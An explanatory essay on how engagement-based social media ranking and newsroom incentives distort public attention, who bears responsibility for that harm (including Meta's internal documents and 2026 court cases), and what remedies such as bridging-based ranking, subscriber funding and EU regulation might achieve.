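The economist Anthony Downs described a slower pattern in 1972, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts and campaigners care about a problem, though it may already be at its worst. Then some event alarms the public, who are confident that the country can solve the problem. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the present arrangements. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and attention moves to a newer problem. The old one then gets only occasional bursts of interest.

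Downs thought this happens to problems that don't affect most people directly, that persist because someone gains from them, and that are no longer exciting to watch. Heart disease, which affects nearly every family, doesn't fit very well. He also thought the cycle did some good, because the period of alarm usually creates laws and agencies that outlast it. A surge that looks disproportionate in one month may be making up for years of neglect, so a fair measurement of *D* has to cover a long period.

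### Do topics fade faster than they used to?

The best-known evidence that attention is speeding up is a 2019 paper by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*. They studied Twitter's most popular hashtags, which are labels people attach to posts on a subject. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. The 50 places add up to 1,200 hours a day, so the number of hashtags that could pass through them each day rose from about 69 to about 101.

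The researchers also measured how steeply topics rose and fell. If *L*(*t*) is a topic's popularity at time *t*, its relative gain is

[*L*(*t*) − *L*(*t* − 1)] / *L*(*t* − 1)

A topic that goes from 100 posts to 150 in an hour has a gain of 0.5. Losses are calculated in a similar way. Gains and losses both grew over the years, while the typical peak stayed about the same height. Topics were gaining and losing popularity faster.

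They found similar acceleration in phrases from a century of books, forty years of cinema ticket sales, Google searches and comments on Reddit. Wikipedia traffic and citations of scientific papers didn't show it. In their mathematical model, topics spread by imitation, grow stale and compete for a fixed amount of attention. Making people produce and consume material faster in the model was enough to reproduce the acceleration.

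This paper did not measure anyone's attention span, though people often cite it as proof that attention spans are shrinking. A hundred people who each follow one subject for a month could produce the same hashtag data if they started and stopped posting at different times. Hashtags are also an odd measure, because the way people use them changes.

Ranked feeds can't have started the acceleration, because the trends in books and films began long before them, and Twitter made its ranked timeline the default only in 2016, the last year of the hashtag data. Ranking may have sped up turnover since then, or slowed it by keeping popular posts in view for longer. In a 2023 paper, Benjamin Litterer, David Jurgens and Dallas Card identified media storms in nearly two years of online news, and these big stories still lasted for weeks. This is compatible with hashtags vanishing in half a day, because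 a long storm can contain many short-lived hashtags.

### When a few people do most of the talking

People can also misjudge public opinion when they rely on a feed, because it shows only the opinions of those who post, and most people hardly post at all. The Pew Research Center found that, in the year to June 2019, the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 per cent of the tweets about national politics.

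Suppose the ten most active users in every hundred write 97 per cent of political posts. If six of those ten hold an extreme view, and nine of the other ninety do, then 15 per cent of users hold it. But if each person's posts reflect their opinion, the view will appear in about 58.5 per cent of political posts (0.97 × 60 + 0.03 × 10), without anyone lying or any algorithm intervening.

In a 2024 review, Claire Robertson, who led the Upworthy headline study, and two colleagues compared social media to a funhouse mirror. They cite research in which 3 per cent of active accounts were toxic but produced a third of all content. Readers don't seem to correct for this. In a survey that Angela Lee and colleagues published in 2025, Americans guessed on average that 43 per cent of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, when the true figure was about 3 per cent. They guessed that 47 per cent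 of Facebook users had shared false news, compared with about 8.5 per cent in the platform data.

Readers also misjudge how outraged the people posting are. Brady, Luo and colleagues messaged Twitter users soon after they had posted about politics to ask how outraged they felt, then had other people read the posts and guess. The readers consistently guessed too high, especially if they spent a lot of time learning about politics on social media. In follow-up experiments, people who saw a feed full of posts whose outrage readers tend to overestimate thought the whole network was angrier, and its members more extreme and more hostile to their opponents.

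These errors compound. The angriest people post most, and readers then overestimate how angry those people are. Ranking can add to the problem, as in the Bluesky experiment, where the engagement feed made people see their network as more hostile. But letters pages and radio phone-ins also gave the most space to whoever contributed most often. Psychologists have studied such misjudgements since the 1930s as pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view they wrongly think the others hold.

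A few very active users can also be right, and a campaigner who posts forty times a day about a dangerous drug may be doing everyone a service. But the number of posts doesn't measure how many people share a view.

### People who turn away

Some people respond by avoiding the news. The latest survey by the Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at Oxford, covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. *Bad News Overload?* (Richter, 2026) reports that, on average, 42 per cent said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29 per cent in 2017, when the institute first asked. The 2017 survey covered fewer countries, so the change in sample may explain part of the rise. The figures also include people who avoid the news only in small ways, such as switching off the radio at breakfast.

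People can avoid news without being bored by it. In research on young people, the Reuters Institute found that only 35 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 were very or extremely interested in news in 2025, compared with 52 per cent of people over 55. Yet 42 per cent of young people said they avoided it, about the same as the average for everyone in the 2026 survey. In the institute's 2025 survey, people most often said they avoided news because of its effect on their mood (39 per cent), and 31 per cent felt worn out by the amount of it.

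People may be avoiding the news simply because events have got worse. Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) describes audiences as increasingly uneasy about political, economic and technological turbulence, and people might avoid accurate reports of a war as readily as sensational ones. The survey can't separate the effect of grim events from that of sensational coverage. Its question about avoidance dates only from 2017, so it also can't show how common avoidance was before ranked feeds.

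News avoidance could make the distortion worse, because editors see clicks only from the people who stay. Suppose 60 of a site's 100 readers prefer calm headlines and 40 prefer alarming ones. If 30 of those who prefer calm headlines give up on news, 40 of the remaining 70 readers, or 57 per cent, will prefer alarming ones. The editor's dashboard will then show a majority preference for alarming headlines, although no reader has changed their mind.

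### Gloomier headlines

Headlines in American news outlets became more negative between 2000 and 2019. David Rozado, Ruth Hughes and Jamin Halberstadt used language models to label the emotions in 23 million headlines from 47 outlets for a 2022 paper. The share of headlines expressing anger rose by 104 per cent and the share expressing fear by 150 per cent, while the share of emotionally neutral ones fell by 30 per cent. Right-leaning outlets were more negative on average throughout the period.

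These are relative changes in categories that started small, and a program's classification of anger may not match a reader's. The period also includes the attacks of 2001, two long wars and a financial crisis, so some of the gloom was surely justified.

The trend had begun before Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006. An earlier study by Kalev Leetaru scored the tone of New York Times articles from 1945 to 2005 and found that they became much gloomier between the early 1960s and the early 1970s, when the paper had no click data and little competition except from television. Feeds may still have made the later part of the trend steeper, since they spread negative articles further. But newsrooms were installing live dashboards in the same years, and we can't tell from a count of angry headlines whether an editor was responding to the feeds or the dashboards.

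## If nobody planned the harm, who is responsible for it?

People can be responsible for harm they never planned. A landlord who ignores a tenant's complaint about a gas smell doesn't want an explosion, but most people would blame him if one happened. How much blame a platform or newsroom deserves for distorting public attention depends on what its staff knew, when they knew it and what else they could have done.

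### From ignorance to intent

It helps to separate four cases, which call for different evidence:

| Harm | What the decision-makers knew | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen | Nobody had predicted it | No warnings on file before the harm appeared |
| Tolerated | It was likely, but they went ahead | Warnings that reached them, and no serious search for a fix |
| Kept for growth | It was real, and a fix would reduce it | A test of the fix, and a decision to reject it because of its cost |
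| Intended | They wanted it | Orders to cause it, or attempts to restore it when it faded |

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal law, ranks blame in four levels, from negligence through recklessness and knowledge to purpose. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, so people can be at fault for harm they didn't foresee.

We can tell intended harm from harm kept for the sake of growth by asking how the person behind it would react if the harm stopped and nothing else changed. An executive who keeps an angry feed because it brings people back would be delighted to have the visits without the anger, but a propagandist who wanted people angry would have failed.

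A company can cause harm unknowingly at first and later knowingly allow it to continue for the sake of growth, all without changing its code. Suppose it launches a ranking formula in January and nobody expects trouble. In June an analyst warns that the formula rewards insults. In October a test shows that changing a weight in the formula would cut insults by a fifth and visits by half a per cent, and the executives reject the change. The formula is the same in November as it was in January, but the company now knows that it rewards insults and how to reduce the harm.

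Something like this happened at Facebook after it changed its ranking formula in 2018. According to the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reporting on internal documents, staff had stopped boosting posts about politics and health that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In April 2020 they proposed doing the same for other subjects. After a meeting with Mark Zuckerberg, one of them wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the measure of the interactions the formula rewarded. This is one employee's account of a meeting, but it is unusually direct evidence that a company let a harm continue to protect growth. A Facebook vice-president told the newspaper that people will exploit any such formula in some ways, and that the company had a team to deal with this.

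### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson thought it too simple to blame the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision. He also objected to blaming the organisation as a whole, because that treats the official who protested the same as the one who pushed the policy through.

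Thompson proposed judging each person separately. Officials are responsible if their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance they couldn't help. They are still responsible even if someone else would have done the same. At a platform, this standard could apply to the engineer who set the weight of a reply, the manager who made comments a team target and the executive who rejected the fix. An analyst who wrote a warning and sent it to the right people has a good defence.

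The philosopher Philip Pettit has pointed out a serious gap in this approach, which is that a group can decide badly when every member has reasoned well. Suppose three executives agree to change a formula only if the harm is serious and the proposed fix would work:

| Executive | Is the harm serious? | Would the fix work? | Change the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
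| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of them think the harm is serious and most think the fix would work, but the formula stays in place. Ben and Carla each voted sensibly given what they believed, so if we judge only individuals, we may find nobody to blame. Pettit concludes that we should also hold the company itself responsible, which gives its members a reason to adopt better procedures. American courts have sometimes treated a company's knowledge as collective. In 1987 a federal appeals court accepted that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know.

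Pettit's answer works for a company because a company can make decisions. It doesn't work for the market in which platforms, newsrooms, creators and readers respond to each other, because that market has no board to hold responsible.

### Responsibility without blame

Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, developed her "social connection model" for harms of this kind. Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops. Factory owners, brands and shoppers mostly follow accepted rules and pursue ordinary goals, yet together they keep workers in terrible conditions. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), published after her death, Young argued that everyone who contributes to such a process shares a responsibility to help change it. This responsibility concerns the future and doesn't imply guilt.

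Young argued that how much a person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others. Platforms have the most power over engagement ranking, because they can change a weight overnight. Successful creators benefit from the current system. Readers have an interest in better coverage but little power alone. Editors and advertisers fall somewhere in between, and they could use their existing professional bodies to agree on different measures of success.

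Martha Nussbaum raised the most damaging objection in her foreword to the book. If people have a duty to act and do nothing for years, she argued, at some point we should blame them for it, because otherwise they can go on neglecting the duty without ever being blamed.

Nussbaum seems right, at least about platforms. An advertiser who has just learned how ranking works should help improve it, but an executive who was warned about it five years ago should also explain the delay. Thompson's approach is better for judging that executive. Young's is more useful for judging an editor who follows a false story because every rival does, since blaming one editor would do little to change what the others reward.

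### What company documents disclosed

Most of the documents that became public in 2025 and 2026 came from lawsuits about children's mental health. They bear on public attention only indirectly, by showing what staff knew about features designed for engagement.

In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen measured the effects of quitting Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). School districts suing the company allege that Meta then shut the research down. A spokesman said Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025).

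Meta may have a point, since people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. But flaws in a study of a possible harm are usually a reason to run a better study. Meta had also planned to use the project to study polarization and news consumption, according to Legal Reader, so evidence about public attention may have been lost too.

Judging companies by what they knew can discourage them from finding out, because nobody can prove that a company knew about a harm it never studied. Courts can limit this problem by asking what a careful company would have discovered.

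The fullest record is New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which Judge Bryan Biedscheid issued against Meta in August. Witnesses testified that an internal report had identified autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like" in 2018. A May 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. In August 2022 staff reported that 18.3 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use. A June 2023 presentation included the words "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

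Biedscheid concluded that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers, but he didn't find that Meta wanted to harm them. The documents he quotes are strong evidence that staff recognised a problem and the company carried on. They are weaker evidence that Meta let the harm continue for the sake of growth, because showing that would require a record of someone rejecting a workable fix to protect growth. The presentation on notifications comes closest, since it shows staff expected fewer notifications to reduce use.

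Three of Meta's expert witnesses testified that studies don't definitively show that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid thought they had considered too little of the evidence. He accepted another expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they wouldn't have had without social media. That estimate relies partly on a 2023 survey of students, so it may include some who turned to social media because they were already unhappy.

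### Verdicts, settlements and appeals

The main American cases had reached these results by early November 2026:

| Case | Main claims | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Negligence and failure to warn | $6 million in damages in March, under appeal |
| New Mexico against Meta, on child safety | Misleading consumers and creating a public nuisance | $375 million in March and $567 million in August |
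| A Kentucky school district against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube | Costs to schools of harm to students | Settlements in May on undisclosed terms |
| 51 attorneys general against Meta | Harmful design, deception and misuse of children's data | Proposed settlement in August |
| New Mexico against Meta, on privacy and content | Deceptive public statements | Verdict for the state in September, penalty left to the judge |

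In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube to blame for a woman's depression and anxiety and made Meta responsible for 70 per cent of the damages (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Meta answered that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube was not a social media site (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies then appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection when Meta and then Snap settled (for Snap, see Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

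The New Mexico nuisance case raised the problem of many hands. Meta pointed out that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram, and that poverty and many other things affect their mental health. Biedscheid replied that a company can be liable for contributing to a nuisance even if others did too. He drew on a Californian case about makers of lead paint, and ordered Meta to repair the damage "to the extent of its contribution". Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and treated harm to children as the pollution. Meta promised to appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026).

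The Kentucky district was a test case for about 1,200 similar ones, as Fortune (2026) reported, so its settlement left the larger dispute open.

Under the proposed settlement with the attorneys general, Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt similar protections (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026). Some of the restrictions on teenagers' use would also tighten if rivals agree to them (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The parties evidently accept that a platform acting alone may lose users to its competitors. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and a court must still approve the deal (Claims Journal, *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $16.7 Billion in Social Media Case*, 2026).

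None of these cases decided whether feeds distort public attention, and American law makes a case on that question hard to bring. Biedscheid distinguished the design of Meta's platforms from their content, which the First Amendment protects. Section 230, a federal law, also shields websites from liability for what their users post. Someone who sued because a feed promotes scandals over climate policy would be complaining about content, and would probably lose.

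New Mexico's September case came closest to the subject. The jury found 26 of 29 statements by Facebook and its executives wilfully deceptive, including some about hate speech and misinformation (Hendrix, 2026, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*). But it found that the state hadn't proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). Meta said it disagreed with the verdict and had a First Amendment right to manage its platforms. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations, and the state is seeking the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. The total would be about $219 billion, more than Meta's 2025 revenue. The penalty would punish Facebook for what it told the public, but wouldn't establish that Facebook's ranking was harmful.

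### Does Elon Musk direct the ranking on X?

X is the hardest case for the view that nobody plans these distortions. Its owner has strong political opinions, posts constantly and can give orders to its engineers.

The best evidence of direct control dates from February 2023. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that Musk was angry because a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl had got more views than his own. According to the report, about 80 engineers worked on the problem, and the company then multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk denied that his posts had been boosted above normal levels. The report relied on company insiders, but it fits the extra reach that Efstratiou and colleagues found for Musk's posts in the ranked feed that month. The code Twitter published in March also contained a label for Musk's posts. Engineers said they used it only to collect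 statistics, which suggests that someone wanted to know how changes affected his reach.

In January 2025 Musk announced a change to the ranking because "too much negativity is being pushed that technically grows user time". By his own account, he knew that the ranking was promoting too much negativity because it increased use, and he could order a correction.

It is harder to show that Musk tilted the ranking towards the political right. In 2024 the Australian researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts jumped by 138 per cent around 13 July, when he endorsed Donald Trump. Republican accounts also gained views compared with Democratic ones. But a gunman had tried to kill Trump that day, so people had good reason to pay more attention to Musk and to Republicans even without any change to the ranking.

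Twitter's ranking also favoured the right before Musk owned it. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues found this tilt in the 2020 ranking, two years before the sale, when few people suspected the company's management of wanting to favour the right. Efstratiou and colleagues found no separate advantage for leaning right in February 2023. The shift in opinion that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X that summer could therefore have come from a tilt that Musk inherited.

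Inheriting a biased formula wouldn't clear the owner of responsibility, though. If he discovers that it helps his side and leaves it alone for that reason, he wants the result even though he didn't cause it. The code would be the same if he had never noticed the bias.

Outsiders can't tell which of these is true because they don't know what Musk has asked engineers to do since 2023, or which changes X tested and rejected. Dated records of instructions, experiments and launches would be much more informative than another release of the code.

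### Campaigns that exploit existing incentives

Organisers of deliberate influence campaigns can benefit from incentives they didn't create. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, published about 80,000 posts on Facebook between 2015 and 2017. Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, told the US Senate in 2017 that about 29 million people had received these posts directly, and that up to 126 million in total may have seen them because other users liked, shared or followed them. By that estimate, ordinary users' engagement supplied about three quarters of the audience. The campaign still made up only about one in 23,000 of the posts people saw, and exposure doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

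Ranking can contribute even more to the harm. In a 2021 MIT Technology Review article, Karen Hao described an internal Facebook report from October 2019. It found that pages run by troll farms, many of them in Kosovo and Macedonia, were reaching 140 million Americans a month. Three quarters of those people had never followed any of the pages and saw the posts because Facebook's system showed them. Many page owners in the region wanted advertising money and had little interest in American politics. They had learned from the same figures as the propagandists and often posted similar material.

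Discovering an organised campaign doesn't refute the structural account, which holds that incentives produce the distortion. A campaign explains who wrote certain posts and why, but not why those posts reached people who had never heard of the author. The organisers are still fully to blame for their deception, even if incentives helped it spread.

The structural explanation could still be wrong in a particular case. Investigators can test it by removing the suspected campaign's accounts and measuring how many hostile posts remain. Suppose these posts made up 10 per cent of a feed beforehand. If their share falls to 9 per cent and stays there, the campaign was responsible for about a tenth of them. If it falls almost to zero, and nobody else starts writing such posts to win the same rewards, somebody had planned most of the harm.

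## What would change the incentives, and at what cost?

The most direct way to change what a feed rewards is to add something besides engagement to its ranking formula. Companies and researchers have tested this more thoroughly than any other remedy, and in the better tests it brought small benefits while people used the platforms slightly less.

### Penalties that take months to pay off

Platforms get quality scores by paying people to rate posts, by training a program on those ratings, or by applying simple rules. Facebook's "click gap" rule gives a lower ranking to websites that get far more visitors from Facebook than expected from their standing on the rest of the web. LinkedIn tries to predict whether a post shares "knowledge and advice".

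Long tests at Facebook and YouTube suggested that penalising clickbait and tabloid-style videos reduces use at first but increases it later, so the main drawback for a platform is the delay. If such a penalty reduced use by 0.5 per cent for three months and then raised it to 0.2 per cent above its original level, the platform would break even seven and a half months after the improvement began (0.5 × 3 ÷ 0.2). The usual two-week test would show only the loss, so running longer tests may do as much good as a better quality score.

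Someone also has to decide what counts as quality, which is easy for pages full of advertisements and much harder for political coverage. A quality score also doesn't measure importance. An accurate, well-written article about a shark bite would pass every check, even if forty like it had already been published.

### Asking about single posts

A platform can also ask people about a particular post, for example "Is this post worth your time?" Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop with seven platforms, five of which were already using such surveys in some form. Most engagement comes from a small, active minority, but a platform can survey a random sample, so the answers represent quieter users too.

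The answers cover very few posts. Someone who sees 200 posts a day and answers one question a month gives an opinion on one post in 6,000. The platform therefore trains a model on everyone's answers to predict what each user would have said about every other post. The model uses features of the post, the user and the user's past engagement. The ranking formula can then weight this prediction as it does a predicted like.

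One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. Such predictions account for only 4 per cent of the variation in answers, but they can still help a feed pick a few posts out of many. If predictions and answers follow a joint normal distribution, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions will average 0.35 standard deviations above the mean in people's real answers. A typical post from that tenth would be rated above about 64 per cent of all posts, compared with 96 per cent if the predictions were perfect.

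Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some subjects, such as cats, than for others, such as politics. People also tend to rate everything a 4 or a 5 out of 5, so YouTube once offered a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would say they were "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Several platforms said at a workshop that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was correlated with long-term user retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

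### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved of by people who usually disagree. Imagine two political groups of 100 people each, who see the same five posts:

| Post | Approvals in group A | Approvals in group B | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at group B | 40 | 2 | 42 | 2 |
| Insult aimed at group A | 3 | 36 | 39 | 3 |
| Accurate report that a politician from group B took bribes | 30 | 5 | 35 | 5 |
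| Plan for a new hospital | 16 | 15 | 31 | 15 |
| Cat falling off a piano | 14 | 16 | 30 | 14 |

A feed that ranks by total approval puts the two insults first, while one that ranks by the lower of the two groups' approval figures puts the post about the hospital first and the insults last. But the second feed also puts the post about the cat above the one about the bribes, because group B doesn't want to hear about the bribes. This second method, called bridging, can bury true and important news that one side dislikes. It would have hurt the campaign against segregation in 1950s Alabama.

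Bridging does seem to pick out better material in practice. In a 2020 study, Facebook found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. X uses a version of bridging to choose Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to misleading posts. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that notes chosen this way scored higher for helpfulness and for correcting false information. But a note has a narrower purpose than a post, since it only has to be right about one claim.

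### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest public test of such ideas is an experiment Stray and colleagues ran during the 2024 American election. They invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, had a panel of experts judge the entries, chose three and added two of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the top 30 to 50 items in their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds and sent them to a server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared.

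The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. The researchers randomly assigned each person either one of the five rankers or unchanged feeds.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, not significant |
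| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Lower, not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value | Lower, not significant |
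| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, on subjects the person already followed | −0.044 SD |
| **All five together** | | **−0.027 SD** |

The combined effect would move an average person past about 1 per cent of the population. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party rather than warmer towards the other. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. There was no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy for opponents, wellbeing or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

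Chance is not the most likely explanation for the effect on polarization, because all five rankers moved it in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues got a similar result by a different method. With ten main outcomes, though, a treatment that did nothing would still pass the usual 5 per cent test on at least one of them about 40 per cent of the time, if the outcomes were independent. The size of the effect is what people in the industry would expect, since the workshop's participants reported that changes to ranking usually move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

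Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes (about 19 seconds) more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has already found the best available trade-off between social good and business. That's reasonable, but the extension worked only on computers. Some people may have moved time from their phones, where X's ordinary ranking still applied, in which case the measured gain overstates the increase in their total time on X.

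The exception was Diverse Approval, the closest of the five rankers to textbook bridging. It significantly reduced time spent on X and had no clear effect on the other two platforms. So the encouraging result for X comes from the other rankers, and a company that adopted strict bridging for political posts might well see people use its platform somewhat less.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations overall. The decline came mainly from Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). Both replaced or diluted the posts people had chosen to see with posts from accounts they didn't follow, and news is often unpleasant. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had no significant effect on people's experiences, which makes it the best of the five for a platform to try. However, it wasn't reliably better than the version that left toxic posts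 alone.

Other ways of reducing partisan hostility have larger immediate effects, averaging 5.4 degrees in a review cited by Stray and colleagues. But most of those were one-off encounters, which would be impractical to repeat with every voter each month, while a platform can leave a new ranking running for all its users.

### Choices that few people make

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmically ranked ones. But among the heaviest users, 38 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 44 per cent preferred algorithmic ones.

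Few people act on this preference. A study of Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1 and 10 per cent of users had opted out of the ranked feed. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of their users touched any control other than the follow button. An internal Meta document from 2021 suggests that people may mean what they tell pollsters, but that many keep the default setting. When users had to turn on a setting that hid like counts, 0.72 per cent did, but when Meta hid the counts by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. The default changed the result so much that neither figure shows how many users really wanted the counts hidden.

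Whoever picks the default feed has enormous power because few people change it. A chronological default would reach almost everyone, but the 2020 experiments suggest that it would also show people more untrustworthy material and considerably reduce their use of the platform. Making the chronological feed optional has much smaller drawbacks because so few people choose it, but that also means it does little to improve public attention.

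Platforms can make controls easier to find, and one platform raised participation tenfold this way. Even when few people use a control, platforms can learn from their choices and improve other people's feeds. This may help the public more than the control's direct effect on its users' own feeds. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on clicks of the small "X" that dismisses a post, and used its predictions in ranking. Posts scored 3.3 per cent higher on "worth your time" and 4.3 per cent higher on leading to useful political discussion, while inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

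### Newsrooms that answer to subscribers

A newspaper funded by subscriptions has less reason to pursue every click, since a reader who feels cheated by a headline may cancel. It also has a reason to publish things people will still value at the end of the month. In 2020 Luc Bronner, the editor of Le Monde, reported that the paper had cut the number of articles it published by a quarter over two years while its online audience and paid circulation grew. The paper had also hired more journalists, and there was no comparison group, so this doesn't show that publishing less caused the growth, only that the paper could grow while publishing less.

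The source of a newspaper's income affects what it prints, but taking away advertising doesn't automatically produce a better paper, because advertising has paid for a lot of good reporting. When French television began to carry advertising in 1968, national newspapers lost more advertising revenue than local ones. Charles Angelucci and Julia Cagé found that the national papers responded by producing less of the content that takes the most journalistic work. Each reader had become less valuable, so attracting readers with costly reporting was less profitable. Maria Petrova found that in 1880s America, independent newspapers were more common where advertising was more profitable, because papers there could do without a political party's money.

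Subscription income can weaken the pull of clickbait but strengthen narrative capture, because subscribers have biases too. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared the language of American newspapers with that of members of Congress and found that a paper's slant followed its potential readers' politics much more closely than its owner's. Suppose a paper has 100,000 subscribers, 70,000 of them on one side of politics, and a story offends that side so much that 2 per cent of those 70,000 cancel. At $100 a year each, the paper loses $140,000 a year, which it could have avoided by not running the story.

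Paywalls also shut people out. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied three local American newspapers that introduced paywalls and found that visits fell by about half, and by more among young people. People who pay may be better informed, while others get their news from whatever is free.

Another approach is to keep traffic figures from reporters, as the New York Times did in 2013 and the technology site The Verge did at about the same time. There is decent evidence that these figures matter. Angela Lee, Seth Lewis and Matthew Powers found that stories with more clicks tended to get better positions later on the home pages of American online newspapers. Hiding the figures should weaken that link, but we can't tell from these data what editors would use instead, and journalists might go back to writing for each other.

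A newsroom can also change the metric on its dashboard. It could count regular readers, for instance, or the articles people read just before subscribing. The second measure favours whatever people read last. A year of solid court reporting may persuade someone that a paper is worth paying for, but this measure will credit the subscription to the recipe they clicked on just before signing up.

### Why one firm may not move alone

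If a healthier ranking raised a platform's profits, the platform would only need to discover this, and the long tests of clickbait penalties suggest that some improvements are of this kind. The harder cases are those in which users leave for a rival. Suppose two platforms each decide whether to reduce hostile political posts, with these invented annual profits in millions of dollars (A's first, then B's):

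| | B keeps its ranking | B changes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its ranking** | 50, 50 | 60, 35 |
| **A changes** | 35, 60 | 52, 52 |

If B keeps its ranking, A earns 50 by doing the same and 35 by changing. If B changes, A earns 60 by keeping its ranking and 52 by changing. A therefore earns more by keeping its ranking whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, they end up with 50 each, although both would earn 52 if they both changed, perhaps because fewer users would give up on social media altogether.

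Creators make the problem worse because someone who posts the same video on four platforms will make the version that does best overall. A single platform with different rewards may therefore get little new material in return for what it gives up.

A fine can change the outcome, because a platform that expects to pay more than 15 million for keeping its ranking does better by changing it, even if its rival doesn't. An agreement would also work if each platform could check that the other was keeping to it. Some terms of Meta's proposed settlement with the American states follow this logic and depend on what rivals do.

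The dilemma depends on the numbers, which companies have an interest in exaggerating. Given the 19 extra seconds a day on X, some changes might cost a platform nothing even if it acts alone. But if both firms earned 45 after changing, only the public would gain from a common rule, so the firms would not want one and someone else would have to impose it.

### What the law requires of feeds

The European Union has gone furthest with its Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. More importantly, they must assess the risks their systems create (Article 34) and take reasonable and effective measures against them (Article 35). Those risks include harm to civic discourse, elections, health and children, so the law could in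 principle cover a distortion of public attention.

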